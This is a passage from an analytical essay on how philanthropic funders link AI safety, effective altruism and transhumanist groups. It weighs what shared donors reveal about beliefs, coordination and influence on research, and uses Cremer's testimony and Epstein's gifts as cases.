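| Health charity and AI group | 900 | 18% | 0.005 | 4.50 | 28% |
| Two AI groups | 45 | 1% | 0.25 | 11.25 | 70% |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 100% | | 16.15 | 100% |

The funder's network consists mostly of health groups, with a few AI groups, if every tie counts equally. When the ties are weighted, the funder mainly connects AI groups with one another, and the tie between any one malaria charity and any one AI group is close to zero.

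Weighting supports the critics on one point, since it confirms that AI safety funding has been concentrated. Open Philanthropy supplied about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget in 2020, so a link between MIRI and another group equally dependent on it would have a weight of 0.36. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc describes AI safety as almost entirely funded by two people. That was closer to the truth a few years ago. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The new funders it lists include national institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia, and venture capitalists, who invested about $268 million in safety startups.

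The weights measure only shared dependence. Two groups that each get half their money from the same funder may compete for the same grant and disagree about everything. Published diagrams also often connect organizations through several links rather than one shared donor. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. The entry does not show that xAI received any of it.

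AI ethics organizations also share funders. bradleclerc reports that ten progressive foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years. Ford also bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's estate sold. Counting financial links would therefore connect Ford's grantees, including critics of the AI industry, to Anthropic.

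### From a shared donor to shared beliefs or a common plan

How strongly a shared donor suggests shared beliefs depends on how often donors without those beliefs would have made the same gifts. Suppose that 20 percent of wealthy donors to AI safety hold the whole TESCREAL outlook, and that 60 percent of those who hold it also fund a rationalist group. Because the field is small, 30 percent of the others do so too. A donor who funds both then has a probability of holding the outlook of

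(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33 percent,

up from 20 percent. Now suppose that the second gift is for life extension, and that only 5 percent of donors without the outlook would make it. The probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the two results differ for a real reason. Giving to both MIRI and LessWrong is weak evidence about a donor's wider views, because people who worry about AI have often supported both. Giving to both MIRI and aging research is stronger evidence. Thiel's and Buterin's giving therefore supports Gebru and Torres's claim better than that of Moskovitz, whose life-extension grants came late, through SFF's evaluators. But the donors' statements also matter, and Thiel's giving is weaker evidence because he has spent years attacking most of the bundle.

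Inferring recipients' beliefs from their funding is even harder, since many of the Future Fund's grantees were not longtermists. A recipient has to want the money and be willing to do the work, but often has nothing else in common with the funder.

Donors in these movements coordinate some of their giving. Open Philanthropy added money to the grant competition that Musk had funded, Tallinn and Moskovitz both drew on SFF's applicants in 2026, and Thiel invited his friends to fund eight charities at once. Gebru also points out that members of these movements go to the same conferences and join one another's groups. These contacts make coordination possible and a purely accidental overlap unlikely.

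The donors in these examples coordinated over which groups to fund, but there is much less evidence that they agreed on what those groups should achieve. Tallinn and Moskovitz, for example, often chose very differently among the same applicants. Showing a common plan would require records of donors agreeing on a goal and dividing up the work, such as one funding a company while another funds regulation that favors it. In the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, disappointed backers kept starting or funding rivals, which looks more like a series of failed plans than a common one.

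### Whether funders influence what recipients say

A donor can affect what a field says by telling recipients what to write, by choosing people who already agree, or by being someone researchers are afraid to offend. The best-known testimony concerns this fear and comes from Carla Cremer, who publicly described what happened while she and Luke Kemp were writing their 2021 paper criticizing the methods of existential risk research.

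Cremer and Kemp sent drafts of their paper to more than 20 reviewers and reached version 28 before publishing. Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The dispute was partly about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. According to her, senior scholars warned them in private that criticizing central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Others thanked them privately but would not have dared to write such a paper.

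Cremer added that they did not know whether the fears were justified, and she gave no example of a funder punishing a critic. Her account is also one side of a dispute. Some of the reviewers may have just thought the paper was bad, and she acknowledged that some had accused it of lacking rigor. Still, fear can silence people even if funders would have tolerated the criticism. That silence leaves almost no evidence, because no database records the papers that scholars drop after a private warning.

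Will MacAskill replied that he was sorry about the pressure and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and he asked people who wanted such money to contact him. The offer counts against the idea that leading funders wanted no dissent, but it does not entirely solve the problem, because critics who accepted would depend on the person or movement they were criticizing. Cremer went further, proposing that effective altruism break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and make funding decisions more open.

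Some recipients have criticized their funders without obvious harm. Moskovitz gave large sums to Lightcone and MIRI in 2026, although Habryka had argued with him in public and Yudkowsky had attacked Open Philanthropy's forecasts. But both critics were well-known founders with other donors to turn to. Junior researchers have less protection, so the founders' experience is weak evidence about the people Cremer was worried about.

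*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that grants and publications seldom rise together. One would expect them to if money dictated what researchers studied. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, whereas money for governance research arrived before the publications. The $1 million presumably leaves out what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams, so the mismatch may have more to do with who funds the work than with whether funding influences it. Still, it suggests that philanthropists have not set the whole agenda.

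Funders may have more influence through the institutions that bring people into the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field developed and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Donors in these cases have funded examples of nearly all four, including 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. If the people who advise students, run the forums and award the prizes already worry about extinction, researchers can adopt that concern without being told to. *Whose Safety?* adds that this concern with catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. This influence is real, but a persuasive argument would have spread through the same institutions.

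### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

The financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein also gave money to transhumanists, and his case is an unusually clear example of the difference between a donor's views and a recipient's. The New York Times reported in 2019 that he had told scientists he hoped to spread his DNA by having women bear his children at his ranch in New Mexico. It also reported that one of his charities gave $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity Plus. His foundation paid $100,000 toward the salary of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to Goertzel's résumé.

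The association's beliefs cannot have come from that gift, because Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded it 13 years earlier. Epstein chose a group whose interest in improving human beings appealed to him. His choice is evidence about him, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that the group shared his plan for the ranch. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that a eugenicist found something congenial in transhumanist ideas, but they already support that point in their historical argument, with much better evidence than the $20,000 gift.

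Harvard's own review, published in 2020, found that Epstein had given the university $9.1 million between 1998 and 2008, about 75 times the two transhumanist payments combined. The largest gift, $6.5 million, helped establish a program on the mathematics of evolution. Epstein was much closer to Harvard than to Humanity Plus, whether measured by links or by dollars, but few people would infer that Harvard's biologists shared his views on breeding.

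The Times article gives one example of how a donor's opinions can affect a discussion. Epstein argued at a Harvard session that feeding and treating the poor would lead to overpopulation. The psychologist Steven Pinker rebutted him with research on infant mortality, and a colleague later told Pinker that he was no longer welcome at Epstein's gatherings. Epstein did not change Pinker's mind, but he could choose whom to invite the next time. Pinker had a secure job and lost little, but a researcher whose salary came from Epstein would have had a reason to keep quiet.
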